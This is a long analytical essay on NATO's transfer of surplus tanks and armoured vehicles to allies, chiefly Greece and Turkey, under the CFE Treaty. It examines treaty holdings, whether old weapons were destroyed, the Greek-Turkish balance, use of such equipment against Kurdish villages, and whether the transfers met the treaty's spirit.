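These figures look high for second-hand weapons, averaging more than $430,000 per item, including several hundred troop carriers. By comparison, when the United States offered Greece 110 M60A1 tanks as ordinary surplus in 1990, it put their original cost at $38.8 million, or about $353,000 each. Pentagon rules priced surplus equipment at 5 to 50 per cent of its original cost, depending on condition, but the Army generally used 5 to 10 per cent for vehicles in any condition. The $940 million therefore seems closer to the weapons' original cost than to what a buyer would have paid for them in 1992.

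The valuations mattered because the law on the Eastern Mediterranean balance required the President to consider the value of the transfers, not the number of tanks, and to count gifts from other NATO countries as well as American ones. The act did not specify a ratio, but in each fiscal year from 1992 to 1994, Greece received exactly 70 cents in American military loans and grants for every dollar that went to Turkey. The ratio for the treaty transfers was close to this, at 66 cents to the dollar.

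The European donors, by contrast, gave slightly more to Greece (540 items) than to Turkey (500). Across all donors, Greece received 82 weapons for every 100 that Turkey received. The balance clause thus shaped the split between the two rivals but did not limit the total they could receive. Both could receive hundreds of better tanks at the same time without upsetting the balance as the act defined it.

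## Were older weapons destroyed in exchange?

Greece and Turkey had no room for more tanks under their ceilings, so they had to scrap an old one for every better one they received. According to Block, independent British and American defence experts said in July 1993, eleven months into the programme, that both countries were apparently failing to destroy their old weapons, which raised fears that the region was becoming a dumping ground for arms.

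The British government was less concerned that October. According to Hansard, Baroness Chalker, a minister, answered that both countries had "already destroyed over 100 tanks" and would continue.

That was not many. Greece was 144 tanks over its ceiling before it received 840 more, and Turkey was 28 over before it received 1,017. If their reduction liabilities rose by one tank for every tank received, as the treaty's rules implied, the totals were:

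Greece: 144 + 840 = 984

Turkey: 28 + 1,017 = 1,045

A quarter of this was due by mid-November 1993, four weeks after the minister's answer: 246 tanks for Greece and about 261 for Turkey. But the treaty let recipients take delivery of weapons before scrapping older ones, so figures from 1993 could not show whether the exchange took place.

### The tank count in Greece and Turkey

Both countries declared their holdings every year, and the figures show tanks piling up and then disappearing.

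| Tanks in the treaty area | Greece | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| At signature | 1,879 | 2,823 |
| July 1992 | 1,971 | 3,008 |
| Late 1993 | 2,458 | 3,358 |
| Late 1994 | 2,139 | 2,954 |
| November 1995 | 1,735 | 2,608 |
| National ceiling | 1,735 | 2,795 |

The figures for July 1992 and November 1995 come from a table in the inspection agency's history on the Federation of American Scientists site. The figures for the two years in between come from a Korean text that South Korea's Ministry of Unification published. The text appears to be a translation of Lachowski's *Conventional arms control and security dialogue in Europe*, a chapter in the 1995 yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

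The build-up that worried experts in July 1993 was real. Late that year Greece had 31 per cent more tanks than when it signed the treaty, and Turkey had 19 per cent more. Together with Norway they held 6,078 tanks on NATO's flank, 1,378 more than the zone's limit of 4,700. This was legal because the limit did not take effect until November 1995. By then Greece was exactly at its ceiling and Turkey was 187 tanks below its own.

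The number of tanks that each country got rid of follows from what it started with, what it received and what it had left:

Greece: 1,879 + 840 − 1,735 = 984

Turkey: 2,823 + 1,017 − 2,608 = 1,232

Greece's own total is slightly higher. According to a Greek defence ministry text from about 1997, hosted by RESDAL, a Latin American network of defence researchers, the country destroyed 1,052 tanks, or five for every four it received under the programme. The extra 68 may mean that Greece also acquired some tanks outside the programme. The British American Security Information Council's count of 916 tanks received, which Block cites, would imply 1,060 disposals, eight more than Greece reported.

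The 1,232 Turkish tanks left the count, but some of them may have survived. Turkey could have moved tanks to the part of its south-east outside the treaty area, which borders Syria, Iraq and Iran (Hansard 2003). Such moves did not count towards its reduction liability, however. Since every NATO member met its reduction goals, Turkey presumably destroyed about 1,045 tanks or otherwise reduced them under the treaty's procedures. The other 187 could have been scrapped or moved outside the treaty area.

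The result does not depend much on which transfer figures are right. Hansard (1995) reports that Turkey received only about 850 tanks, and even with that figure, about 1,065 would have left the count.

The same arithmetic suggests that both countries were on schedule even in 1993. If all the gifts had arrived by the end of that year, Greece had got rid of 261 tanks, just enough to meet the first deadline, and Turkey had got rid of 482.

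The exchange did happen, although the evidence is mostly Greece's and Turkey's own declarations. In the first year, according to GAO, American inspectors watched the destruction of 94 per cent of the equipment that the former Warsaw Pact countries scrapped. Inspectors watched Greece and Turkey less closely, because NATO members did not inspect one another and the eastern countries sent few teams. Eastern inspectors did count the tanks at some NATO bases. Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, counts 2,351 inspections of all kinds across both groups by the end of the reductions. Outside the war zones of the Caucasus, inspectors found serious violations only in isolated cases.

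The declared totals also do not show which tanks the two armies scrapped. Both had good reason to scrap their worst tanks first. If they kept all the tanks they were given, those tanks made up 48 per cent of Greece's fleet in November 1995 and 39 per cent of Turkey's, and the rest came from older stock or other sources. SETA (2024), a Turkish think-tank, still lists M60s and their predecessor, the M48, among the tanks that Turkey's army plans to replace.

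### Armoured vehicles

There was much less of an exchange in armoured combat vehicles, because Greece and Turkey both started well below their ceilings. Turkey's holdings rose from 1,502 vehicles at signature to 2,450 in November 1995, and Greece's from 1,641 to 2,324.

The programme explains only part of this growth. Turkey gained 948 vehicles but received 534 from allies under the transfer plan, so at least 414 came from somewhere else. Greece reports destroying 428 armoured vehicles. If all of them counted under the treaty, it must have acquired about 761 from other sources:

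2,324 + 428 − 1,641 − 350 = 761

Some of these may have been German. Wallner writes that Germany met a "substantial part" of its liabilities by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies. The 855 items in the Pentagon's transfer table are about 8 per cent of what Germany had to cut, which is hard to reconcile with Wallner's claim unless Germany also sold or gave away weapons outside the programme.

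Greece reports destroying 192 artillery pieces and 285 mortars, and it received 255 pieces. Only mortars of at least 100 millimetres counted under the treaty, so the totals destroyed and received may not be comparable. Greece's declared artillery fell by 97 between July 1992 and November 1995 and ended exactly at its ceiling.

Turkey's total holdings across all five kinds of weapon rose by 45 over the same period. It had 400 fewer tanks but 391 more armoured combat vehicles, 18 more artillery pieces, 27 more combat aircraft and 9 more attack helicopters. Greece's total rose by 599 and Portugal's by 94, while every other NATO member with forces in the area ended with a lower total.

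These changes are measured from 17 July 1992, which makes Turkey's record look better because gifts had already begun to arrive by then. The Bundestag's *Rüstungstransfers alliierter Streitkräfte an die Türkei* (1993), a German government answer to a parliamentary question, states that the United States had been meeting much of its liability through transfers since February 1992. This also explains how the Americans seemed to deliver some 1,500 heavy weapons within two months of the programme's official start. Turkey's combined total of tanks and armoured combat vehicles fell by 9 from July 1992, but rose by 733 from the treaty's signature.

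### The tanks at Buccino

The United States, on the other hand, cut up its 639 M47 tanks, 632 of them at Buccino, although the tanks it gave away were enough on their own to meet its reduction liability.

Italian contractors started work at Buccino on 28 January 1993. The treaty specified where to cut a tank, how long the cuts had to be and how much metal to remove. According to the inspection agency's history on the Federation of American Scientists site, workers had to cut through the breech ring at the back of the gun, the barrel, one of the pivots that held the gun in place, and the hull.

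The Pentagon already wanted to get rid of these tanks, so its lawyers' worry about the November 1993 deadline changed only the timing. The Pentagon agreed to the $1 million surcharge in September 1992, before the work began. According to GAO, the officials who set policy wanted an impeccable compliance record and did not consider the extra cost when they decided.

The money protected the United States for only a year. Under the lawyers' reading, gifts did not count towards the interim targets. If that reading had also applied to the second deadline, in November 1994, the United States would have had to destroy 1,139 tanks, or 60 per cent of its original liability, but it had stopped at 639. The shortfall of 500 made no difference because no other country had ever argued for this reading.

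Buccino is good evidence that American officials took the treaty seriously. It is less useful for judging whether transfers weakened the reductions, because the United States had no use for the M47s and transferred its newer M60s to allies.

### What a fall in holdings can mean

Between July 1992 and November 1995, the number of NATO tanks in the treaty area fell by 9,941 to 14,156, which was 5,844 below the group's limit of 20,000. The cut was far larger than the treaty required, since the members above their ceilings had exceeded them by a combined 5,480 tanks when the treaty was signed.

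It would be easy to read the drop as 9,941 tanks destroyed. But a country's holdings can fall in three ways:

- **Destruction:** the country scraps or converts a tank under the treaty's procedures.
- **Transfer:** it gives the tank to an ally in the area. Its own figure falls by one and the ally's rises by one, so the group's total stays the same until somebody scraps a tank.
- **Withdrawal:** it ships the tank out of the area, to its own forces elsewhere or to a foreign buyer. The group's total falls, but the tank still exists.

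Some countries found selling weapons more attractive than destroying them. Wallner estimates that Germany's reductions cost more than 100 million marks and argues that such costs gave governments a reason to export their surplus. Belarus stopped destroying equipment in February 1995 and said it would rather sell its spare tanks. It resumed destruction that October, after Germany promised help. Several countries also lowered the reductions the treaty required of them by declaring that weapons were awaiting export.

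Wallner's figures give a rough idea of how much equipment left the area intact. By November 1995, the two groups had destroyed or otherwise reduced 47,424 weapons under the treaty. Their declared holdings had fallen by 64,854 since July 1992. The difference is 17,430, more than a quarter of the fall. Transfers between allies can't explain this gap, because they cancel out within each group. Some of the gap may come from bad data, since Armenia and Georgia made no declaration in July 1992, but much of it was probably equipment that armies took home, sold or reclassified.

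For NATO alone, a larger share of the weapons left intact. Its members' holdings fell by 27,372, but they probably reduced only around 14,000 or 15,000 weapons under the treaty. This estimate is based on the Korean text, which reports about 12,400 reductions by late 1994, and on Wallner, who says the members had met 90 per cent of their obligations by March 1995.

Governments had better information than this. The Bundestag answer explains that, besides the notices of transfers, every state reported each year how many weapons it had withdrawn from its forces in the area. The published holdings table combines all these changes into a single number.

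### Where the American tanks went

The largest single withdrawal was probably American. The United States declared 5,163 tanks in July 1992 and 1,254 in November 1995, a fall of 3,909. It destroyed 639. If all 1,994 of its gifts left after July 1992, the remainder is:

3,909 − 639 − 1,994 = 1,276

But some of the gifts left earlier, which makes the remainder larger. Starting from the signature avoids this problem, because every tank in the programme had to have been in the area on that day. The United States held 5,904 tanks then, so its total fall was 4,650:

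4,650 − 639 − 1,994 = 2,017

The United States therefore withdrew roughly 2,000 tanks over the whole period, including at least 1,276 after July 1992. It gave about the same number to allies and destroyed about one in seven of the tanks that left its count.

The later figures confirm that the United States took many tanks home. The Korean text puts American holdings at 2,110 tanks in late 1993, and that number fell by 856 over the next two years. American transfers and destruction had both ended by November 1993, so those 856 tanks must have been withdrawn.

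The treaty did not require these withdrawals. The United States ended up 2,752 tanks below its ceiling. The inspection agency's history, on the Federation of American Scientists site, attributes the American withdrawals to the Gulf War, for which many units left Germany, and to cuts in American forces after the Cold War. It warns against drawing conclusions from the holdings alone. They don't show that the treaty caused the whole decline, or that cascading is the reason all the remaining tanks survived.

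### How many modern tanks did the transfers save?

The holdings don't show whether older weapons were destroyed in exchange, because that depends on what NATO's members would have done if the treaty had banned transfers. A rough estimate is possible if we assume their ceilings would have stayed the same.

Without the transfers, the United States would have had to destroy 1,898 tanks, and shipping them home would not have met this obligation. It would surely have started with the 639 M47s, then destroyed 1,259 M60s. It could have shipped home the other 735 M60s that it gave away. The Netherlands would have had to scrap about as many tanks as it gave to Greece, 169. Germany might not have had to scrap any of the 287 tanks it gave away, because it had thousands of East German tanks to scrap instead.

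This suggests that cascading saved around 1,400 of the 2,450 tanks from destruction, or up to 1,700 if Germany had scrapped its Leopards too.

The weak point is the assumption that the ceilings would have been the same without transfers. NATO's members were already planning to pass weapons on when they divided up their allowance. Without that option, the United States might have insisted on a higher tank ceiling, leaving less for Greece and Turkey. It could then have kept more M60s in Europe, or scrapped fewer, without giving any away.

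It is also unclear how many of the old Greek and Turkish tanks would have survived without the gifts. The gifts raised the number of tanks the treaty required the two countries to destroy from a combined 172 to about 2,000. Many of those tanks were old enough that the two armies might have retired them within a few years anyway, though Turkey's M48s show that an army can keep old tanks for a long time if nothing better arrives.

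## What did the transfers do to Greece, Turkey and the Kurdish conflict?

Most of the transferred tanks went to Greece and Turkey, two allies that had been quarrelling for decades. Their disputes over the Aegean Sea included the limits of each country's waters and airspace and the status of the Greek islands off the Turkish coast. They also disagreed over Cyprus, where Turkish troops had held the north since invading in 1974. *The Eastern Mediterranean* (Cucó, 1995), a report to the parliamentary assembly of Western European Union, a defence organisation, called the disputes a "permanent threat to peace and stability" in the region.

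Greece and Turkey also disagreed about the CFE Treaty itself, whose area of application included the signatories' European islands. Older treaties had demilitarised the Greek islands in the eastern Aegean, and Turkey declared that the new treaty did not change this. Greece declared that the older obligations applied only where later treaties, "including the present one", had not abolished them. In June 1993 it formally objected to Turkey's statement, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Both countries were receiving hundreds of tanks while they disagreed about whether Greece could station any on these islands.

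Meanwhile, Western governments feared that the wars in the former Yugoslavia would spread to Macedonia or Kosovo and draw in Greece and Turkey on opposite sides. The British American Security Information Council (BASIC) warned that NATO might be contributing to this danger. In July 1993, Block published its figures for the tanks delivered so far as a share of each country's starting stock:

Greece: 916 ÷ 1,879 = 48.7%

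Turkey: 1,057 ÷ 3,928 = 26.9%

These figures leave out the old tanks that both countries had to destroy in exchange, though critics doubted they were doing so. The comparison also makes the programme look more uneven than it was. BASIC's starting figure for Greece is the number Greece declared under the treaty, but its figure for Turkey is 1,105 higher than the 2,823 tanks Turkey declared. The extra tanks were probably in the part of Turkey outside the treaty area. Deliveries to Turkey equal 37 per cent of its declared stock.

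Malcolm Rifkind, the British defence secretary, wrote to BASIC's director that the events in Yugoslavia gave no reason to change the programme's rationale, and that the programme helped NATO adapt to the new conditions in Europe. When asked in the House of Lords that October about limits on the transfers, Baroness Chalker pointed to the treaty, according to Hansard. Under the treaty, whatever the two countries received had to fit within their ceilings.

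This argument was right about the eventual numbers, but it did not address the fear of a war in 1993, because the ceilings did not bind until November 1995. If the Yugoslav wars had spread in the winter of 1993, both armies could have fought with every tank they had, old and new, without breaching the treaty.

### Did the balance between them change?

Both countries' declared holdings are a better guide to the balance than the deliveries.

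| | Greece | Turkey | Greek items per 100 Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks at signature, 1990 | 1,879 | 2,823 | 67 |
| Tanks in late 1993 | 2,458 | 3,358 | 73 |
| Tanks in November 1995 | 1,735 | 2,608 | 67 |
| Armoured combat vehicles at signature, 1990 | 1,641 | 1,502 | 109 |
| Armoured combat vehicles in November 1995 | 2,324 | 2,450 | 95 |

The ratio of Greek to Turkish tanks ended where it began. It shifted in Greece's favour for a year or two, while donated tanks were arriving faster than old ones were leaving, and then shifted back. Both fleets shrank by about 8 per cent and improved in quality. Turkey got the newer mix of American tanks, but donated tanks made up a larger share of Greece's fleet, so it is hard to say which country gained more.

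The balance in armoured combat vehicles did change, from a Greek lead when the treaty was signed to a Turkish lead five years later. The programme contributed to this, since Turkey received 534 vehicles and Greece 350. Without those transfers, and with all else equal, Greece would still have been slightly ahead in 1995, with 1,974 vehicles to Turkey's 1,916. The treaty would have allowed a much bigger shift, because it capped Turkey at 3,120 vehicles and Greece at 2,534.

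So the ceilings did prevent a tank arms race between Greece and Turkey, at least from 1995. But a war over the Aegean would have depended heavily on ships and aircraft. The treaty did not limit naval forces, as a British minister confirmed in Hansard, and the NATO programme included neither ships nor aircraft. Both countries were modernising their navies and air forces anyway.

The ceilings also did not apply in Cyprus, which NTI's copy of the treaty does not list as a signatory. Turkish tanks on the island therefore did not count toward the ceilings, although Cucó considered the large Turkish force there one of the main obstacles to a settlement.

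Greece and Turkey did not go to war, though that doesn't show that the transfers were harmless. There is little sign that they shifted the balance of tanks between the two countries. In January 1995, Lord Kennet asked the British government whether the countries' need to defend themselves against each other had been used to justify arming both. In the reply recorded in Hansard, Chalker did not answer that part of the question and said only that cascading let NATO "maximise its defence capabilities".

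### The war in south-eastern Turkey

Turkey was also fighting the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which had waged an insurgency in the mainly Kurdish south-east since 1984. Human Rights Watch's *Weapons Transfers and Violations of the Laws of War in Turkey* (1995) estimates that the war had by then killed more than 19,000 people, displaced two million and destroyed more than 2,200 villages, most of which Turkish security forces had burned down. The report also accuses the PKK of summary executions and of deliberately attacking civilians.

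The study describes 29 incidents between March 1992 and April 1995 in which Turkish forces violated the laws of war, and tries to identify the weapons used and their suppliers. One researcher interviewed witnesses in western Turkey in June and July 1995, and a second visited northern Iraq. Most of the witnesses were Kurdish villagers, some of whom picked out weapons from photographs. Two former Turkish soldiers, whose units had taken part in the abuses, could name the weapons. Where nobody could identify a model, Human Rights Watch inferred the likely supplier from what Turkey owned. For instance, nearly all Turkish military helicopters were of American design, so it described an unidentified one as "most probably U.S.-supplied".

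This method is good enough to show that the security forces used NATO-supplied weapons in abuses, but much weaker for tracing a particular tank to a particular shipment. The incidents also can't show how often each kind of weapon was involved, because they were not a random sample. Human Rights Watch sent the Turkish government 22 questions and received a legal analysis of the conflict, but no answers.

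In June 1995, the US State Department also acknowledged that Turkey had used American equipment in operations during which human rights abuses occurred. But an American official told Human Rights Watch that Turkey would not disclose which equipment it had used in specific incidents.

One of the former soldiers, a conscript at a base in the town of Şırnak in August 1992, gave the clearest account of NATO armour in action. He said the base's guns fired into the town and its M60 tanks later drove in. He also identified older M48 tanks, M113 troop carriers and 105-millimetre artillery. Twenty-two civilians died in three days and most of the 25,000 residents fled. The government claimed that hundreds of guerrillas had attacked, but it produced no prisoners or bodies.

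In October 1993, a convoy with tanks and armoured vehicles entered the village of Zengök, in Muş province. Witnesses said soldiers burned the houses, and that artillery and tanks then shelled what was left. Five people who went back the next day were later found burned to death, bound together with chain and cable. None of the witnesses could identify the tanks' model.

However, Human Rights Watch found that troop carriers and armoured cars were the armoured vehicles most often involved in abuses, mainly because battle tanks were little used in the fighting. Its gravest examples of the misuse of American weapons concern helicopters and aircraft. In March 1994, for example, two warplanes bombed the village of Kuşkonar and killed 24 civilians. Soldiers usually destroyed villages by burning the houses, which required no heavy weapons.

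### How much of this equipment came from cascading?

Human Rights Watch called the programme "a major arms bonanza" for the campaign in the south-east. But its figures for American deliveries in 1992 and 1993 combine cascading with a separate programme that gave away surplus weapons or sold them cheaply. Readers can separate the two using the Pentagon's table of transfers, which FAS reproduces.

| American weapons for Turkey | Both programmes (Human Rights Watch) | Cascading only (Pentagon) | Difference |
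|---|---|---|---|
| M60 tanks | 1,509 | 932 | 577 |
| M113 troop carriers | 489 | 250 | 239 |
| M110 howitzers | 147 | 72 | 75 |
| AH-1 attack helicopters | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| F-4E combat aircraft | 29 | 0 | 29 |

On these figures, cascading supplied about three-fifths of the tanks, half of the troop carriers and howitzers, and none of the aircraft or helicopters. Human Rights Watch says only that Turkey "apparently" received these totals. For both troop carriers and howitzers, the number from other sources is suspiciously close to the number cascaded, so the study may have counted some weapons twice. If so, cascading supplied a larger share of the ground weapons.

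Both programmes were small compared with ordinary sales. The United States sold Turkey $7.8 billion of arms in the ten years to 1994. The Pentagon valued the cascaded equipment at $567 million, which was probably close to its price when new.

The same test applies to Şırnak. The M48s were not part of the programme, and neither were the 105-millimetre guns, since the American artillery that Turkey received had a much larger calibre. The M60s and M113s could have come from the programme, because the United States had begun transferring weapons that February. But it was also sending Turkey M60s by the other route, and the soldier had no way of knowing which route the ones he saw had taken.

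German weapons are easier to separate. Turkey reported to the United Nations that it received 85 Leopard tanks and 187 M113s from Germany in 1993, matching the Pentagon table. The aid organisation Medico International reported in 1992 that Turkish forces were using Leopards and BTR-60s, Soviet-designed troop carriers, to clear Kurdish villages. Those Leopards must have come from earlier deliveries. The BTR-60s came partly from East German stocks and do not appear in the Pentagon table.

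No incident in the study can therefore be tied firmly to a cascaded weapon. The programme may still have contributed indirectly to the war, since an army that receives M60s in the west can send its M48s east. This effect was limited for tanks, because Turkey had to destroy an old tank for each one it received.

Turkey was so far below its treaty ceiling for troop carriers that it could add all 534 cascaded vehicles without destroying any it already had. They were M113s, the Turkish army's basic troop carrier. Human Rights Watch linked troop carriers to abuses more often than it did tanks, so this increase is the strongest argument that cascading helped the campaign.

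### Germany's conditions

Human Rights Watch reports that Germany required Turkey not to use German-supplied arms against the Kurds, and that the United States set no such condition. The main test of Germany's condition involved some 300 BTR-60s that Germany had inherited from the East German army and passed to Turkey. These were surplus weapons of a kind that the treaty limited, but they were not part of NATO's transfer programme.

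Photographs and film from Diyarbakır province soon showed BTR-60s in Kurdish areas. The German government replied that the vehicles must be Russian. This was plausible, because Russia had also sold BTRs to Turkey, 115 of them according to Turkey's report to the United Nations. *A special brotherhood in arms* (Landgraeber, 2025) describes how journalists from the German television programme *Monitor* responded to this claim in May 1994. They looked for details that the East German army had added to its vehicles, such as larger mirrors, an infrared spotlight on the roof and brackets for wheel chocks. A former East German officer and a Soviet colonel confirmed that the vehicles in the pictures were East German.

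Landgraeber helped make the broadcast, and one of his colleagues on it also shared information with Human Rights Watch, so the two accounts are not fully independent. But both accounts relied on physical features that anyone could check in the pictures.

Germany halted deliveries three times:

- **1992:** It imposed an embargo over attacks on Kurds. Human Rights Watch says this lasted three months, while Landgraeber says almost six.
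- **Spring 1994:** It stopped deliveries to investigate the BTR-60s. According to Landgraeber, they resumed after four weeks. Human Rights Watch says that Germany lifted the ban after Turkey insisted the vehicles were Russian.
- **March 1995:** It froze sales after Turkish troops crossed into northern Iraq to fight the PKK. It ended the freeze in September and released $110 million towards two frigates.

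None of these halts stopped the cascaded tanks and troop carriers, which arrived in 1993. Germany could delay the next delivery, but it had no practical way to recover weapons Turkey already had. Landgraeber quotes Turkey's prime minister, Tansu Çiller, as saying in 1995, "We are using the weapons we have". Turkey could also buy elsewhere. In 1993 it began to sort foreign suppliers into red, yellow and green lists according to how much they criticised its human rights record, and it bought nothing from those on the red list.

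The condition still had some effect, because it made using BTR-60s against Kurds a breach of a promise. Journalists could investigate the breach, and the German government had to answer for it. British ministers committed themselves to less. Asked about the Human Rights Watch study in December 1995, Chalker said that Britain judged the likely use of defence equipment case by case before allowing its export (Hansard, 1995).

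### The part of Turkey that did not count

The treaty's limits applied only within its area of application, which in Turkey covered the land north and west of a set line. The line began on the eastern border at the 39th parallel, ran west through towns such as Patnos and Tekman to Kemaliye, and then turned south-west to the Mediterranean near Mersin. Diyarbakır, the centre of the campaign against the PKK, lay outside the area, as did Şırnak and Zengök. None of the countries bordering the excluded land was a party to the treaty.

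A tank at Şırnak therefore did not count towards Turkey's ceiling of 2,795 tanks or the flank zone's limit of 4,700. If Turkey moved a tank there from Ankara, its declared holdings would fall by one, and it could add another under the ceiling. *Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs suspends participation in Treaty on Conventional Forces*, an article on the Cypriot news site Defence Redefined, argues that Turkey could escape any of the treaty's restrictions this way.

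That claim is too strong for the years of the transfers, when moving a tank across the line did not count as destroying it. Turkey could not accept an M60 and send an M48 to Şırnak instead of destroying it. But once it had destroyed an old tank, it could station the M60 wherever it liked.

The attack helicopter figures suggest how much equipment could go uncounted outside the treaty area. Human Rights Watch lists 38 Cobras in the Turkish army, but Turkey declared only 20 attack helicopters in the area in November 1995, according to the holdings table that FAS reproduces. The other 18 or more were presumably based in the south-east. The 1,105 extra tanks in BASIC's starting figure also suggest that Turkey kept uncounted equipment outside the area, although BASIC may have counted differently.

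The same boundary applied to inspections. Hansard (1996) records that when Lord Kennet asked in March 1996 whether American arms for Greece and Turkey had been within the treaty's terms and fully transparent, Chalker cited its provisions for exchanging information and "intrusive verification". But the treaty limited only holdings within its area of application, and inspectors had no right to visit bases outside that area. Satellites could photograph those bases, but tanks there did not count towards the treaty's ceilings.

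Few other outsiders could look either. The State Department barred its staff from the south-east between May 1993 and May 1994 because of the fighting. When staff did travel there, Turkish authorities kept them away from villages that soldiers had allegedly destroyed.

The treaty offered one remedy. A country could withdraw if another built up so many treaty-limited weapons outside the treaty's scope that they posed an obvious threat to the balance in Europe, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This provision was meant for cases like a Soviet build-up beyond the Urals. It did not help Kurdish villagers, because tanks shelling a Turkish town did not threaten the balance between states.

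### If the ceilings had covered the whole country

Extending the treaty to all of Turkey would have closed some of these gaps. Turkey would have had to declare its forces in the south-east and admit inspectors to their bases. If BASIC's figure is right, Turkey would also have had to destroy about 1,100 more tanks, unless NATO had given it a higher ceiling. NATO would probably have given it one, as it did for Turkey's armoured vehicles.

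Even then, a large part of the force fighting the PKK could have stayed outside the limits. The treaty exempted armoured combat vehicles held by organisations that performed internal security functions in peacetime. The Jandarma, Turkey's rural police force, fits that description, so its vehicles would presumably have been exempt in both Istanbul and Diyarbakır. It used BTRs and other armoured vehicles but no tanks, and Human Rights Watch considered its regular and special units among the worst abusers in the region.

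The army's troop carriers would have counted towards Turkey's ceiling on armoured combat vehicles, but in November 1995 Turkey was still 670 vehicles below it. An M113 that carried soldiers to burn a village could have been declared, inspected and within the limit. The ceilings restricted only the number of weapons Turkey could hold in the places they covered. Restricting their use required a condition like Germany's, and enforcing that condition took leaked photographs and someone who could recognise the mirrors.

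## Did cascading evade the spirit of the treaty?

The transfers kept to the letter of the treaty, which let one ally take over another's reduction liability. Anyone who objected to them on treaty grounds had to appeal to its purpose instead. There are three such objections, and the evidence for each is different:

- The transfers spared weapons that should have been destroyed.
- They modernised armies under a treaty meant to make attack harder.
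- They shifted the destruction onto obsolete stock, so NATO gave up little that it wanted to keep.

Campaigners came close to making the first two objections. In 1993 the think-tank BASIC attacked the programme for sending tanks into a region close to war, and in a 1995 study of Turkey, Human Rights Watch objected to giving better weapons to an abusive army. Both groups cared mainly about where the weapons went. The objection about obsolete stock, that only the oldest weapons need be destroyed, has no obvious author. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee presented the same point as an advantage.

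There seems to be no documented Soviet or Russian complaint about cascading itself. Koulik and Kokoski report that ten days after the signing, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitriy Yazov, pointed out that NATO would outnumber the Soviet Union alone by 1.5 to 1 in tanks and armoured combat vehicles. In 2007 Russia demanded a cut in the total that NATO could hold, according to SIPRI. When Russia left the treaty in 2023, its foreign ministry accused NATO countries of circumventing the restrictions (Daily Sabah, 2023). These complaints concern NATO's overall strength, whereas cascading moved weapons within NATO's total. The lack of complaints about cascading is weak evidence that Moscow approved of it, because Moscow had bigger grievances and was itself facing accusations in 1991.

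### How much escaped destruction

Comparing the Pentagon's list of transfers with the holdings and ceilings of early 1991 gives a rough balance for the whole programme:

| | Liability removed from donors | Liability added to recipients | Change in what NATO had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 2,354 | 2,370 | +16 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 1,013 | 57 | −956 |
| Artillery pieces | 411 | 401 | −10 |

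NATO therefore had to destroy about as many tanks and guns as it would have without the programme. It had to destroy slightly more tanks, because the United States gave away more than it needed to cut. The programme changed which tanks survived, probably saving 1,400 to 1,700 fairly modern ones.

For armoured combat vehicles, however, the figures support the objection. NATO's members avoided destroying nearly 1,000 of them, about 13 per cent of the number they originally had to destroy, without having to destroy older ones instead. The allies still stayed within ceilings that the treaty let them set.

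Destroying the M60s may not have achieved much. According to an American paper from 1993 on the FAS site, the US Army had 1,435 M60A3s in Europe and cascaded 1,311 of them. It had another 3,976 in the United States, and a worldwide survey had found few takers. Nothing in the treaty stopped Washington from cutting up the M60s in Germany and sending Turkey others from the United States, as long as Turkey was under its ceiling by November 1995. A ban on cascading wouldn't have made M60s scarce, though it would have made modernisation slower and more expensive, and Congress might have objected to the cost.

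### Better tanks under a treaty against attack

Koulik and Kokoski explain why the treaty could not account for improvements in quality. A tank's value in an offensive depends on its armour, firepower and mobility. The negotiators settled for features an inspector could check from outside, mainly weight and gun size. They left out stabilised guns, which let a tank fire on the move, because an inspector would have had to look inside to find them. Limits on laser rangefinders would have been pointless, since an army could refit them soon after the inspectors left.

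The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, did try to measure quality. It scored each model of weapon and added up the scores. Its 1991 memorandum is printed with a statement by the chief American negotiator (Woolsey, in *CFE Treaty Called "Some Reasonable and Decent Fences"*). On these scores, the Warsaw Pact's ground forces in central Europe had an advantage of about 1.5 to 1 in 1988. Once states had carried out the treaty, NATO would have an advantage of about 1.7 to 1 over the Soviet Union alone. The Office warned that such ratios are only a rough guide, but they do show that equal numbers did not mean equal strength.

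Cascading did not increase NATO's lead in central Europe, because it moved tanks out of the region. Most of them came from the zone where the treaty's negotiators feared a surprise attack. Moving 1,994 American tanks to southern Europe also served the purpose of the treaty's zones, which was to keep weapons from massing near the border between the alliances.

The transfers gave better tanks to Greece and Turkey, which both border Bulgaria. The treaty let Bulgaria keep 1,475 tanks against their combined 4,530, so it would have been outnumbered three to one even without the transfers. There appears to be no record of Bulgaria objecting.

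### The case for the transfers

The treaty's permission for transfers is explicit, and NATO's members used it for its evident purpose.

The former Warsaw Pact states had the same right, but only NATO was still an alliance that could make much use of it. The Soviet Union could have offered its best surplus tanks to its five former allies, whose ceilings allowed them a total of 6,850. But their governments were asking Soviet forces to leave, and the countries had thousands of surplus tanks of their own.

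The ceilings also held beyond 1995, and NATO did not use the transfers to fill its allowance. In January 1999 NATO and the three countries about to join it, Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, had a total of 16,540 tanks, according to the Arms Control Association. That was well below the 20,000 that the treaty had allowed the original sixteen members alone.

The transfers gave more NATO armies the same tanks and troop carriers, and therefore the same spare parts and training. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff told GAO that the equipment would also strengthen the allies' defences. This is a military benefit rather than an arms control one, but it explains why NATO's members would agree to deep cuts, since they could lose a fifth of their tanks and still end up with better-equipped armies. They might have been less willing to accept a treaty that forced them to destroy their good tanks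 while their allies kept bad ones.

Finally, the treaty's purpose was to limit forces, not to destroy as many weapons as possible. Woolsey compared it to a set of fences that would keep any state that turned aggressive from straying as quickly or as far. The effect of such limits depends on how many weapons each side has left.

### What the preamble supports

On numbers, the preamble supports the view that cascading kept to the spirit of the treaty. The copy that NTI publishes gives figures for the promised "lower levels", each the sum of the two groups' ceilings, and NATO's total fell well below its half of each figure. The preamble does not mention destruction, so it does not favour destroying new weapons over old ones.

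Critics have a stronger argument based on the treaty's aim of ending the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action. That capability depends on the quality of weapons as well as their number. An army that exchanges 1,000 old tanks for 1,000 better ones can attack more effectively, even though its declared total hasn't changed. The preamble also says that the treaty is not intended to harm any state's security interests. Bulgaria could have quoted this, and Greece and Turkey could have quoted it against each other.

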